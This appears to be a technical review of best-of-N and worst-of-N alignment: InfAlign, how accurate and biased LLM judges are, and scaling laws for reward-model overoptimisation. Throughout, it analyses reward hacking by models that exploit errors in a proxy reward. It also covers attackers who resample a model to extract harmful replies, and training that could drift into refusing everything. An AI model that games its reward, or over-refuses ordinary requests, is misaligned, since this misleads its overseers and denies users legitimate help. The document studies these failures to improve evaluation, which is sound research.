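The average raw gain is 1.6 points, nearly all of it from the letter. A model that improved only its letters would gain 1.5 points on average, and one that improved only its recipes would gain 0.1. With calibrated rewards, each would gain 0.2.

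The arbitrary level of each prompt's scores causes a separate problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the best solution. But InfAlign's next step takes an exponential of the reward, which turns an added constant into a multiplier. With the paper's multiplier of 10 in the exponent, adding 0.5 to every raw score for a prompt would make that prompt count 148 times as much. Calibrating first removes the problem because it uses ranks, which don't change when a constant is added.

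Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses to each of ten helpfulness prompts and compared the raw scores with the responses' ranks. The mean gap between score and rank was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Applying one formula to all prompts, such as squaring the scores, left the gap above 0.15, while calibrating the scores separately for each prompt reduced it to 0.02.

Calibrated rewards are also easy to interpret, since a model's average calibrated reward is its win rate against the base model, as scored by the guide. But calibration keeps only the ranking of responses, not the size of the differences between them. If all 100 responses to a simple factual question are nearly equally good, calibration still spreads them between 0 and 1, and training gives those trivial differences as much weight as the difference between a threat and a polite refusal.

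Calibration also can't correct a guide that ranks responses wrongly, because it keeps the order of any two responses to the same prompt. Balashankar and colleagues added "Sure" to the start of the preferred helpful responses in the training data and an apologetic refusal to the start of the preferred harmless ones. They then tested reward models on pairs with the phrase on the rejected response instead. The calibrated reward models were more accurate than the uncalibrated ones, which the paper presents as evidence that calibration reduces reward hacking. This result is puzzling because calibration alone couldn't have produced it. Some other difference in how the models were trained probably did.

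### Rewarding the top or the bottom of the range

The second step transforms the calibrated reward, u, to suit the procedure. For best-of-N the new reward is exp(10u), and for worst-of-N it is −exp(−10u). The table shows both, with the best-of-N reward divided by its maximum for readability.

| Share of base-model responses beaten | Reward for best-of-N | Reward for worst-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00005 | −1 |
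| 10% | 0.0001 | −0.37 |
| 50% | 0.007 | −0.007 |
| 90% | 0.37 | −0.0001 |
| 100% | 1 | −0.00005 |

The best-of-N version rewards excellent responses, even if the model produces them only some of the time, because best-of-N will discard the rest. Turning a bad response into an average one adds almost no reward. In the worst-of-N version, nearly all the reward comes from avoiding the bottom of the range, and improving an average response adds little.

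The number 10 came from a simulation. Balashankar and colleagues proved that, under idealised assumptions, the win rate and KL divergence after a procedure like best-of-N don't depend on the base model or reward model. They could therefore compare transformations on a toy "language model" whose responses are numbers between 0 and 1. Untransformed ranks were best for single responses. exp(5u) came close to the best possible tradeoff between win rate and divergence for best-of-2, as did exp(10u) for best-of-4. The proof assumes that the reward being maximised also decides which response wins, so it would hold even for a reward model that scored responses on something unrelated to quality, such as their number of commas.

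The last step is reinforcement learning with PPO and a KL penalty. Training with nine penalty strengths produces nine models, one for each point on the plot of win rate against KL divergence. Preparing the ranks takes about 29% of the total training time.

### The three tests

Balashankar and colleagues tested best-of-4 on the Anthropic helpfulness data and the Reddit summaries, and worst-of-4 on the Anthropic harmlessness data. The guiding reward model was built on PaLM-2 S. In the dialogue tests, the base model was also PaLM-2 S, fine-tuned on the preferred replies. Helpfulness and harmlessness had separate reward models, which avoids Controlled Decoding's problem of mixing the two in a single score.

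The dialogue reward models were trained on 44,000 helpful and 42,000 harmless comparisons. These counts match the part of Anthropic's data that came from its earliest assistant model, so the training pairs probably left out replies already improved by best-of-N or RLHF. That would be a handicap for InfAlign, because its best-of-N reward depends heavily on telling excellent replies from good ones.

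The judge was a reward model built on PaLM-2 M, a larger model in the same family, and trained on the same datasets. InfAlign beat the best competing method by up to 3% on helpfulness, 8% on summarisation and 5% on harmlessness, according to the judge's scores. The competing methods included IPO and several that train a model to imitate its own best-of-N output.

An early draft reported gains of 8–12% for best-of-4 helpfulness and 4–9% for worst-of-4 harmlessness, but according to its results section, these were gains over training with an uncalibrated reward. The smaller figures are more useful to someone choosing a method because they measure InfAlign's improvement over the strongest alternative.

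The gains on helpfulness and summarisation were larger with best-of-32 than with best-of-4, as one would expect if InfAlign is tuned to the sampling procedure. InfAlign also helped with a procedure that draws responses until one beats 85% of the base model's or 32 attempts have failed. On best-of-4, it beat a version of GRPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, though this version kept the original base model as its reference instead of updating the reference during training.

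The paper doesn't specify which model picks the best or worst of the four responses, but its description of the results suggests that the judge does. If so, the same scores choose the response and decide the win, so the selection is never wrong by the test's standard. Both models benefit from this, so it doesn't automatically favour InfAlign. But a developer would have to select with an ordinary guiding reward model and might see a smaller gain.

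Some evidence for the general idea of training for best-of-N doesn't rely on a judge model. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow et al., 2025) applied it to maths problems, where a program can check the answer, and raised the best-of-N accuracy of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, from 26.8% to 30.8%. Later work, such as *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, trains one model so that inference-time methods can steer it towards any of several goals. For dialogue and summaries, the evidence that InfAlign's gains are real improvements depends on PaLM-2 M's judgments.

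### Is a judge with 77% accuracy good enough?

PaLM-2 M matched 77.7%, 77.0% and 76.4% of the human labels on the three datasets. Balashankar and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their judge and human preference, but defend the judge by pointing out that human raters often agree with each other less than 77% of the time.

The agreement rates reported for the datasets support that claim. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on 72% of summary pairs, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with its workers on about 63% of dialogue pairs. PaLM-2 M therefore predicts a labeller's choice about as well as another person, and perhaps better. But a win rate depends on which mistakes a judge makes as well as how many.

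Suppose first that the mistakes are random. Let w be the true win rate and a the probability that the judge is right about any pair. The judge reports a win when the method's response is better and the judge is right, or when it is worse and the judge is wrong:

observed win rate = a·w + (1 − a)(1 − w)

With a = 77% and a true win rate of 70%, the observed rate is 0.77 × 0.70 + 0.23 × 0.30, or about 61%. Random mistakes pull every win rate towards 50% and shrink the gap between two methods, here to 54% of its true size. On this assumption, InfAlign's 3-point lead on helpfulness would be a true lead of about 5.6 points, and the judge's mediocre accuracy would make the method look worse than it is.

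That correction is too generous, because the 77% comes from comparing the judge with individual labels, which contain mistakes. When the judge disagrees with a careless label, the judge may be right. Its accuracy at predicting what most people would prefer is probably higher than 77%.

OpenAI's summary data allow a rough estimate. If labellers' mistakes are independent, a single label in those data matches the majority view about 83% of the time. A judge that matched the majority view with probability a would then match a single label with probability 0.83a + 0.17(1 − a). Setting this equal to 77% gives a ≈ 91%.

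| True win rate | Observed if a = 77% | Observed if a = 91% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 58% |
| 70% | 61% | 66% |
| 80% | 66% | 75% |

With 91% accuracy, a 3-point observed lead would correspond to about 3.7 true points instead of 5.6.

The estimate assumes that all pairs are equally hard and that disagreement is noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced most disagreement in preference datasets to causes such as vague tasks and differences in response style. If half the raters want a short answer and half want a thorough one, the judge has no majority view to recover, and averaging more labels won't produce one.

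Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing a judge on pairs where people agree. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) uses 500 harmlessness questions on which four workers independently picked the same response. High accuracy on such a set is better evidence that a judge follows a shared view of harm. But it is less useful for predicting how the judge will handle close comparisons, which two good methods will often produce.

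### How a judge's mistakes can create a gain

The formula with a single a assumes that the judge is equally likely to err in either direction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general version, with one accuracy for pairs where the method's response is better and another for pairs where it is worse. The distinction matters a great deal. Imagine a method that is no better than the base model, so that its true win rate is 50%. The judge is right 85% of the time when the method's response is better, but only 69% of the time when it is worse. Its overall accuracy is still 77%, yet it reports a win rate of

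0.50 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.31 = 58%

A judge could even be right every time the method's response is better but only 54% of the time when it is worse. Its accuracy would again be 77%, but it would give a 73% win rate to a method that had improved nothing.

Errors become lopsided like this when the judge and the guide share them. A PaLM-2 S guide trained on the Anthropic workers' choices could learn their preference for web links, and InfAlign would then train the model to include more links. A PaLM-2 M judge trained on the same choices could favour responses with links and count them as wins. The problem wouldn't show up in the judge's accuracy, because favouring links would help it match the workers' labels.

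In this respect the judge is less independent than the one Mudgal and colleagues used. PaLM 2-L compared replies according to written instructions, whereas InfAlign's judge was trained on the same labels as the guide. The larger judge may well avoid some of the guide's idiosyncratic mistakes, but nothing in particular prevents it from reproducing biases found throughout the labels.

Shared errors would mainly inflate the gains of all the trained models over the base model. They could also inflate InfAlign's lead over its competitors, since exp(10u) pushes hardest towards the responses that the guide ranks highest, which tend to include the overrated ones. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the argument that people agree with each other less than 77% of the time can't rule it out, because it concerns only the number of mistakes, not whether the judge and the guide make the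 same ones.

Correcting the win rate afterwards is also risky. Fiedler compared two language models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, using other language models as judges. One measure of a judge's quality is its accuracy on correct answers plus its accuracy on wrong ones, minus 1, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 means it is always right. A judge that is right 77% of the time in both cases scores 0.54. One of Fiedler's judges scored about 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. When Fiedler applied the same correction to both models, a comparison on these questions confidently favoured the wrong model.

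PaLM-2 M's accuracy has a similar limitation. Balashankar and colleagues measured it on pairs from the datasets, but they used PaLM-2 M to judge responses from models trained to score highly, and its accuracy may differ between those models.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared raw judge win rates with a full set of human labels and found a consistent bias. In one case, GPT-4o-mini overestimated the win rate of Claude 4 Opus. The standard correction, which adjusts the raw win rate using the judge's estimated error rates, was almost useless because its intervals had widths of 0.76 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Methods that combined the human labels and the judge's scores more efficiently gave narrower intervals that contained the true value.

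The missing evidence would be fairly simple to collect. People could compare a few hundred of the final responses, and researchers could then check whether PaLM-2 M's errors favoured InfAlign more often than its competitors. Balashankar and colleagues used an automatic judge because human annotation can be expensive, but a sample of this size would cost far less than labelling every comparison.

### How much of a lead could be chance

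Even with a perfect judge, a measured win rate would have sampling error, because the test prompts are only a sample of what people might ask. If a method wins on a share w of n prompts, the standard error of its win rate is √(w(1 − w)/n). With 1,000 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. The table gives 95% margins, which are roughly twice the standard error. Its last column treats the two methods' results as independent.

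| Test prompts | Margin for one win rate | Margin for the gap between two methods |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | ±5.7 points | ±8.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.4 points |
| 1,878 | ±2.3 points | ±3.2 points |

Balashankar and colleagues give neither the number of test prompts nor confidence intervals in their text, but the size of the Anthropic dataset puts a rough limit on the number of prompts. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) had 1,878 helpful and 1,927 harmless test pairs after removing long examples. With about that many prompts, a 3-point lead on helpfulness would be borderline, while a 5-point lead on harmlessness would be hard to explain by chance. With 1,000 prompts, only the 5-point and 8-point leads would exceed the margin of error.

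The true margins of error on the gaps are probably smaller, because the methods answer the same prompts and tend to do well or badly on the same ones. However, "up to 3%" is the largest gap along a curve drawn from several trained models. The largest of several noisy gaps usually overstates the typical one, for the same reason that best-of-N tends to pick an overrated response. A lead across most levels of divergence would be more convincing than a single large gap.

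*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that evaluations with language-model judges typically report a single figure without a confidence interval. It recommends intervals that account for uncertainty about the judge's error rates as well as the sampling of prompts. For InfAlign, such an interval would be wider than one based on sampling error alone.

### What worst-of-N measures about harmlessness

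Most harmlessness tests draw one response per prompt, so they miss rare failures that are easy to find by retrying. A model that gives a harmful response 5% of the time looks fairly safe on such a test, but an attacker who asks four times has about a 19% chance of getting at least one, and one who asks 32 times has about an 81% chance. Reducing the failure rate to 1% would lower these chances to about 4% and 27%. Worst-of-N shows this difference, so it is a better test of safety than an ordinary win rate.

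It is still a relative measure. Suppose the base model gives dangerous instructions in 50% of its responses to a prompt, and the fine-tuned model in 40%. An attacker with four attempts would succeed against the base model 94% of the time and against the fine-tuned model 87% of the time. The fine-tuned model would win more of the comparisons but still fail in most attacks. It would be more useful to report how often the worst response was harmful.

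The imitation attacker is also unrealistic because it picks the response with the lowest score from a reward model, while a real attacker picks the one most useful for the crime. A rude refusal might score lower than a courteous and accurate guide to burglary. The test would then examine the refusal and miss the guide, even though the model had produced both.

Real attackers can also rephrase a question, invent a harmless reason for asking or build up to it over several messages, whereas Worst-of-4 repeats one fixed prompt. Balashankar and colleagues cite attacks that refine the prompt after each failure. The prompts came from Anthropic's red-teaming workers, and many reflect less determination than requests from someone with a real goal and plenty of time.

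A model could do very well on worst-of-N by refusing everything. The transformed reward encourages this, because a flat refusal usually avoids the lowest rewards and a better answer gets almost no extra reward. Balashankar and colleagues trained for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so the harmlessness win rate doesn't measure how many reasonable requests the safer model would refuse.

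## Experiments with a known "gold" reward: when more selection makes outputs worse

Increasing N raises the guiding reward model's score, but the true quality of the selected responses may rise, level off or fall. Measuring these changes takes a great many human judgments, because quality differs little from one N to the next. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of human judges. They treated the scores from this "gold" reward model as the truth, so they could measure the "true" quality of as many responses as they liked.

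### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used models from the GPT-3 family. Their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model came from an earlier project that had trained it on human preferences.

1. A base model wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs. The response with the higher gold score always counted as preferred.
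3. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of those labels.
4. One of the smaller models guided best-of-N, and the gold model scored the responses that it selected.

The researchers shifted and scaled the gold scores so that the base model's average was 0 and the standard deviation was 1. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the base model's average.

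As N increased, the guide's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and later fell. The gold reward followed a simple formula:

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Here α sets how quickly selection improves the responses at first, and β sets how strongly the guide's errors reduce the reward. The curve's slope is α − 2βd, so the reward peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats and an N of about 150.

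| N | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, best-of-16 already achieves 90% of the largest possible gain, and the gain from best-of-1,000 is only 5% below that maximum. The gain would disappear at about 24 million samples. With a much worse guide, where α = 1 and β = 1, the best N would be 2, and the responses would be worse than the base model's by N = 7. Whether a given N is too large therefore depends heavily on the guide.

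Gao and colleagues chose the formula after looking at best-of-N results for N up to 1,000. They then tested it with N up to 60,000, and it predicted the results well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they had already seen.

Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning gave a slightly different formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied this formula to methods that fine-tune on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4 win rates in place of gold rewards. The formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

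### Why the reward turns down

Random error alone doesn't necessarily cause a decline. As in the earlier best-of-4 example, it makes the true gain smaller than the guide's score suggests. Gao and colleagues link this effect to α.

The gold reward declines only if the guide's errors get worse among the highest-scoring responses. Suppose longer answers were better throughout the training data, so the guide learned to score length highly. This works for ordinary responses, but with a large N, best-of-N starts to select responses far longer than any in the training data, where extra length has no benefit or makes the response worse. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind are mostly responsible for β.

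β fell smoothly as the guide grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so larger guides withstood more selection. The trend was regular enough to predict the peak gold reward for a guide of a given size. A larger base model, by contrast, hardly changed where the peak came. One with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, since its responses were better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

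Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to improve outputs by the same amount, and to make them worse by the same amount. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised. This weakens the evidence from plots that compare methods at equal divergence, including those for Controlled Decoding. A fine-tuned model may move far from the base model in ways that have little to do with the reward.

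### How much the guide's training data matter

More training data gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, but training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

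Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and their guides, from a different model family, have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained guides on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

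If the formula holds, doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would add only about 9% as much improvement as increasing it from 600 to 300,000 did.

For the smallest guide, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and log M explained 99.0%, so the two formulas fit about equally well. √M explained only 80.3%, which rules out faster growth. For the two larger guides with noise-free labels, √(log M) predicted significantly better than log M. The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added random errors that changed about a third of the labels. However, they increased M by adding new prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results may not apply to collecting more comparisons on the same prompts.

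Their mathematical model suggests why data and selection have to grow together. In it, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so no method with KL divergence K can gain more than σ√(2K). This limit matches the initial rise in Gao and colleagues' curve. The comparisons impose a second limit, which grows with √(log M), because they give information about only a limited number of responses. Once the second limit applies, a larger N can't help. In this model, ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats of divergence, or roughly ten times as many samples.

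### Four possible outcomes

The rise and fall in these experiments is common, but other patterns are possible. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, the average true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. That allows four outcomes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline.

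The table shows an example of each for best-of-N. It groups the base model's responses by the guide's ranking into the bottom 50%, the next 40% and the top 10%. All responses in a group have the same true reward.

| True reward of the bottom, middle and top groups | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.60 | 2.28 | 2.81 | 3.00 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1.90 | 2.53 | 2.19 | 2.00 |
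| 3, 1, 2 | 2.10 | 1.47 | 1.81 | 2.00 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2.40 | 1.72 | 1.19 | 1.00 |

When N is large, best-of-N nearly always returns a response from the guide's top group, so the average true reward approaches that group's true reward. In the second row, the guide correctly puts the worst responses at the bottom but overrates the top group. Increasing N therefore raises the average true reward at first, because best-of-N avoids the worst responses, but then lowers it as best-of-N selects the overrated ones more often.

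Khalaf and colleagues' theorem allows cases with no decline, despite its name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". In the first row, the guide ranks the groups correctly and more selection always helps.

They also state the theorem too broadly, for any bounded true reward. Suppose the true reward is 0 for the bottom 10% of outputs in the guide's ranking, 4.5 for the next 40%, 3 for the next 40% and 4 for the top 10%. The average is 3.40 at N = 1, rises to 3.52 at N = 2, falls to 3.44 at N = 4 and then climbs towards 4, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with N. For best-of-N, the conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once from the bottom of the guide's ranking to the top, as in every row of the table. Without that condition, a developer who stopped at the first fall could miss a better result at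 a larger N.

### Finding the best N

Khalaf and colleagues tested their ideas in two settings. In the first, a small language model wrote 60,000 responses to a single prompt from the Reddit summarisation data, and a reward model trained on that dataset scored them. The researchers set the true reward equal to this score for all but the top-scoring responses, where they made the true reward fall as the score rose.

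As N increased, best-of-N first improved the true reward and then reduced it. The decline was inevitable because the researchers had built in the misleading scores, but the experiment shows that a small share of them is enough to cause it. When only the top 5% of scores were misleading, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from roughly N = 50 onwards. At N = 50, there is a 92% chance that at least one candidate comes from the top 5%, and best-of-N then has to return one of those.

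The second test used a gold reward model and 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a research dataset of instructions. The guides had only 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 gold-labelled pairs, in some runs with 25% label noise to imitate disagreement between people. With some guides, the gold reward rose and then fell as selection increased. Other guides were so poor that any selection lowered the gold reward.

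To find the best N, Khalaf and colleagues introduced HedgeTune. It starts with a set of responses that have both a guide score and a true reward, and converts the guide scores to ranks between 0 and 1. It then looks for the N at which a small increase would leave the average true reward unchanged. Increasing N makes best-of-N more likely to return responses ranked above e^(−1/N), which is about the 90th percentile at N = 10, and less likely to return those below. N should increase if the responses above this threshold have higher true reward on balance than those below, and decrease if they have lower.

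HedgeTune can tune soft best-of-N in the same way, by adjusting λ with N fixed. In the AlpacaFarm test, a well-chosen λ reached the peak and avoided the decline at larger N. But the average can also stop changing at its lowest point, as in the third row of the table, so a developer should check the result against other settings.

HedgeTune's main difficulty is that it needs samples of the true reward, and anyone who could easily measure that reward wouldn't need a proxy to guide selection. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once with a language-model judge or a more resource-intensive reward model. The chosen N is then the best according to that model's scores, including any errors in them. They acknowledge that an ordinary search over settings can also find a good value of N.

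They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-N with N set to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. With μ = 3, it generates four responses on average. The selected response ranks at about the 77th percentile on average, compared with the 80th for best-of-4, but the KL divergence is 0.49 nats instead of 0.64. When the rewards are uniformly distributed, as they are after conversion to ranks, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the tilted distribution's for the same average guide reward. It can therefore approximate that distribution with little computation, and μ is its only setting. It still selects responses by the guide reward, so it can over-optimise just as best-of-N can.

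### Rare errors and pessimistic selection

A guide can be accurate on average and still fail when N is large. Suppose it overrates 1% of the base model's responses and scores the rest perfectly. A test on random responses would rarely reveal the problem. But if the overrated responses get the highest scores, best-of-4 returns one 4% of the time, best-of-100 returns one 63% of the time, and best-of-500 almost always does. A safety filter that occasionally passes a harmful response has a similar weakness.

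Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this problem mathematically. They measure the guide's quality by ε, the square root of its average squared error on the base model's responses. They measure how well the base model covers good responses by a coefficient, C, which is lower when coverage is better. To calculate C, they divide each response's probability under an ideal way of answering by its probability under the base model, then average this ratio over the ideal responses. If the ideal response is one particular text that the base model writes 2% of the time, C is 50.

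With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most

C/N + ε√N

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response, while the second term grows, because a larger pool contains more of the rare responses that the guide overrates. With C = 50 and ε = 0.01, the total is lowest, at about 0.32, when N is around 460. By N = 5,000 it is 0.72.

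These are worst-case guarantees, so they don't imply that real performance gets worse at that rate. Huang and colleagues prove that the second term is unavoidable for some combinations of base model, guide and true reward. If the base model covers every ideal response well, rather than just on average, best-of-N with a well-tuned N is close to the best any method can guarantee.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It gives each response a weight of

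max(0, (r − λ)/β)

where r is the guide's score, β is a setting that the developer chooses, and λ is a threshold that makes the weights average 1. (These symbols have different meanings from those in the earlier formulas.) The method then picks a response with a probability proportional to its weight. For four responses scoring 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, with β = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0%, 0%, 25% and 75%. With β = 1 they are 3%, 16%, 28% and 53%.

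The advantage is clearest for rare responses. Best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as it was under the base model, so with a large N, overrated responses that made up 1% of the base model's outputs can become almost certain. InferenceTimePessimism limits the increase to a factor of roughly 1/β for rewards between 0 and 1, however many responses it samples. If the factor is 5, those responses can make up at most 5% of the outputs. With the best β, its shortfall is guaranteed to be at most about ε√C, or 0.07 in the example above. But the best β depends on C and ε, which developers usually don't know.

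Huang and colleagues tested the method mainly on questions with definite answers. The true reward for these is whether the answer is correct, so no gold reward model is needed. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, on school maths problems (GSM8K) and on maths and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

| Guide | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, pessimistic | MMLU, best-of-8,192 | MMLU, pessimistic |
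|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 |
| Gemma, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 |
| Llama, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 |
| Armo, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 |

The uncertainty is about one point for each GSM8K figure and five to six points for each MMLU figure, so many of the differences between the methods could be due to chance. The clearest difference is on GSM8K with the weakest guide, where best-of-8,192 did worse than no selection. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but kept N fixed at 8,192 for best-of-N. Even so, best-of-N improved accuracy considerably with the two largest guides.

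These tasks may also understate the method's value. When every answer is either right or wrong, the two kinds of coverage coincide, and the theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N will do nearly as well. Huang and colleagues expect a larger difference on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whole proofs, but leave that test to future work.

### When the reward has to be learned

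Huang and colleagues assume that a guide already exists and has a known level of error. Hanneke and colleagues ask when labelled examples alone are enough to learn to select good responses. In their setup, every response is either good or bad, and the base model has at least some fixed chance of giving a good one to any prompt. The learner sees prompts with several responses each and is told which are good. It must then pick a good response to a new prompt from a fresh set.

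If the base model gives a good response 20% of the time, the probability that 15 samples contain at least one is above 95%. How much the learner must know to recognise a good response is a harder question.

Choosing a good response may require surprisingly little information. Suppose response A is good for every prompt, while response B is good for some prompts and bad for others in no discernible pattern. Nobody could learn to label B correctly on new prompts, but a learner can still choose well by returning A when it is available and B otherwise. If A is unavailable and at least one candidate is good, B must be good. A learner that first fits a yes-or-no reward might wrongly label B as good on a new prompt and return it even when A is available.

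Hanneke and colleagues therefore define an "alignment dimension", which measures only the uncertainty that affects the choice. It is the largest number of response pairs for which the possible reward functions allow every combination of winners, where the winner of a pair is good and the other response is bad. In the example, the dimension is zero because B can never be good when A is bad. They prove that selection is learnable exactly when this dimension is finite.

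Their method learns to compare two responses, then compares every candidate with every other and outputs the one with the most wins. Suppose six candidates are good, nine are bad, and every comparison between a good and a bad one is correct. Each good candidate wins at least nine times, while a bad one can win at most eight, by beating the other bad ones. The winner must therefore be good, even if the comparisons between two good candidates are arbitrary.

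They also show that a pessimistic rule can fail, although their rule differs from Huang and colleagues' method. Their rule accepts a response only if every reward function consistent with the training data rates it as good. It fails, for example, when response A is good on every prompt except an unknown one, where response B is good instead. On any new prompt, either response could be the bad one, so the rule accepts neither. The tournament can still learn that A is nearly always the safer choice.

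Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning a yes-or-no reward first and then selecting with it can fail. This doesn't show that ordinary best-of-N fails, because real reward models give numerical scores that can rank two acceptable responses, and they leave that case open. They also assume that the labels are correct, so their theory covers how to learn from labels but not whether the labels reflect what people want.

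### Errors that a gold reward model can't reveal

Gold experiments also define the gold model's score as true quality. The difference between a guide's score and actual true quality has two parts: the guide's error relative to the gold model, and the gold model's own error. The experiments therefore measure only the first part.

If a gold model had learned the Anthropic workers' preference for web links, for example, the guides trained on its labels would learn it too. The gold reward would then rise as best-of-N selected more replies with links, whether or not the links worked.

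Shared errors can also make the gold reward peak at the wrong N. In the earlier curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at an N of about 150. If the gold model overstates quality by 0.3d, an error that grows with stronger selection, then true quality is d(0.7 − 0.25d), which peaks at an N of about 18 with a gain of 0.49. A developer who trusted the gold curve would generate about eight times as many responses and gain only 0.40, while believing the gain was 1.00.

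The rise and fall is probably real, because people's judgments of Reddit summaries showed the same pattern. The exact values of α, β and the best N are less certain. Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not transfer to real settings because reward models may resemble one another. Their guides and gold model shared an architecture, and the labels contained no random disagreement, so the gold model may have been easier for the guides to imitate than people would be. Aouad and colleagues reduced both concerns by using different model families and adding noise, but they also leave tests with human preferences to future work.

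Using human judgments doesn't remove every error of this kind, since people can choose a response that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold reward model trained on the same feedback would probably have scored the apparent grasp as a success.

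## Checking one reward model with another: accuracy and independence

A reward model used as a judge, even a gold one, can't reveal errors that it shares with the guide. A useful judge must be accurate enough to identify better responses, and it must err on different responses than the guide does.

A calculation shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. Suppose a guide's score is the sum of true quality (variance 1), an error shared with other reward models (variance 0.5) and an error of its own (variance 0.5), all independent and normally distributed. Best-of-4 then raises the guide's score by 1.46 on average, but only half of that, 0.73, is true quality. The table shows the gain that different judges would measure.

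| Judge | Accuracy on random pairs | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| The guide itself | 75% | 1.46 |
| A reward model that shares part of the guide's error | 75% | 1.09 |
| A reward model with equally large but unrelated errors | 75% | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 50% | 0 |

The three reward models are equally accurate, but the gain measured with one is twice the true gain, and with another it is 50% too high. Random scores share no errors with the guide, but they can't detect any improvement.

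### Equal accuracy, different choices

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much equally accurate reward models disagree. They trained T5, an older Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text the model learned from. For each task, they then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models of each size.

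The largest reward models, with 3 billion parameters, matched 71.4% of the labels on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on helpful dialogue, with standard deviations below one point. Although their test accuracies were too similar to tell them apart, they often gave their highest scores to different responses when choosing among many. The table shows how often two of them picked the same response.

| Responses to choose from | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Dialogue, same pretraining | Dialogue, different pretraining |
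|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 86% | 81% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |
| 32 | 50% | 32% | 47% | 35% |

Two responses may be almost equally good, so some of this disagreement is harmless and the scores are more informative. On summaries, best-of-64 raised the guide's own score by 2.21 points. The gain was 1.96 points when measured with reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 points, only 76% of the original gain, with those from other runs. Even 1.68 may overstate the improvement, since all these models were trained on the same labels.

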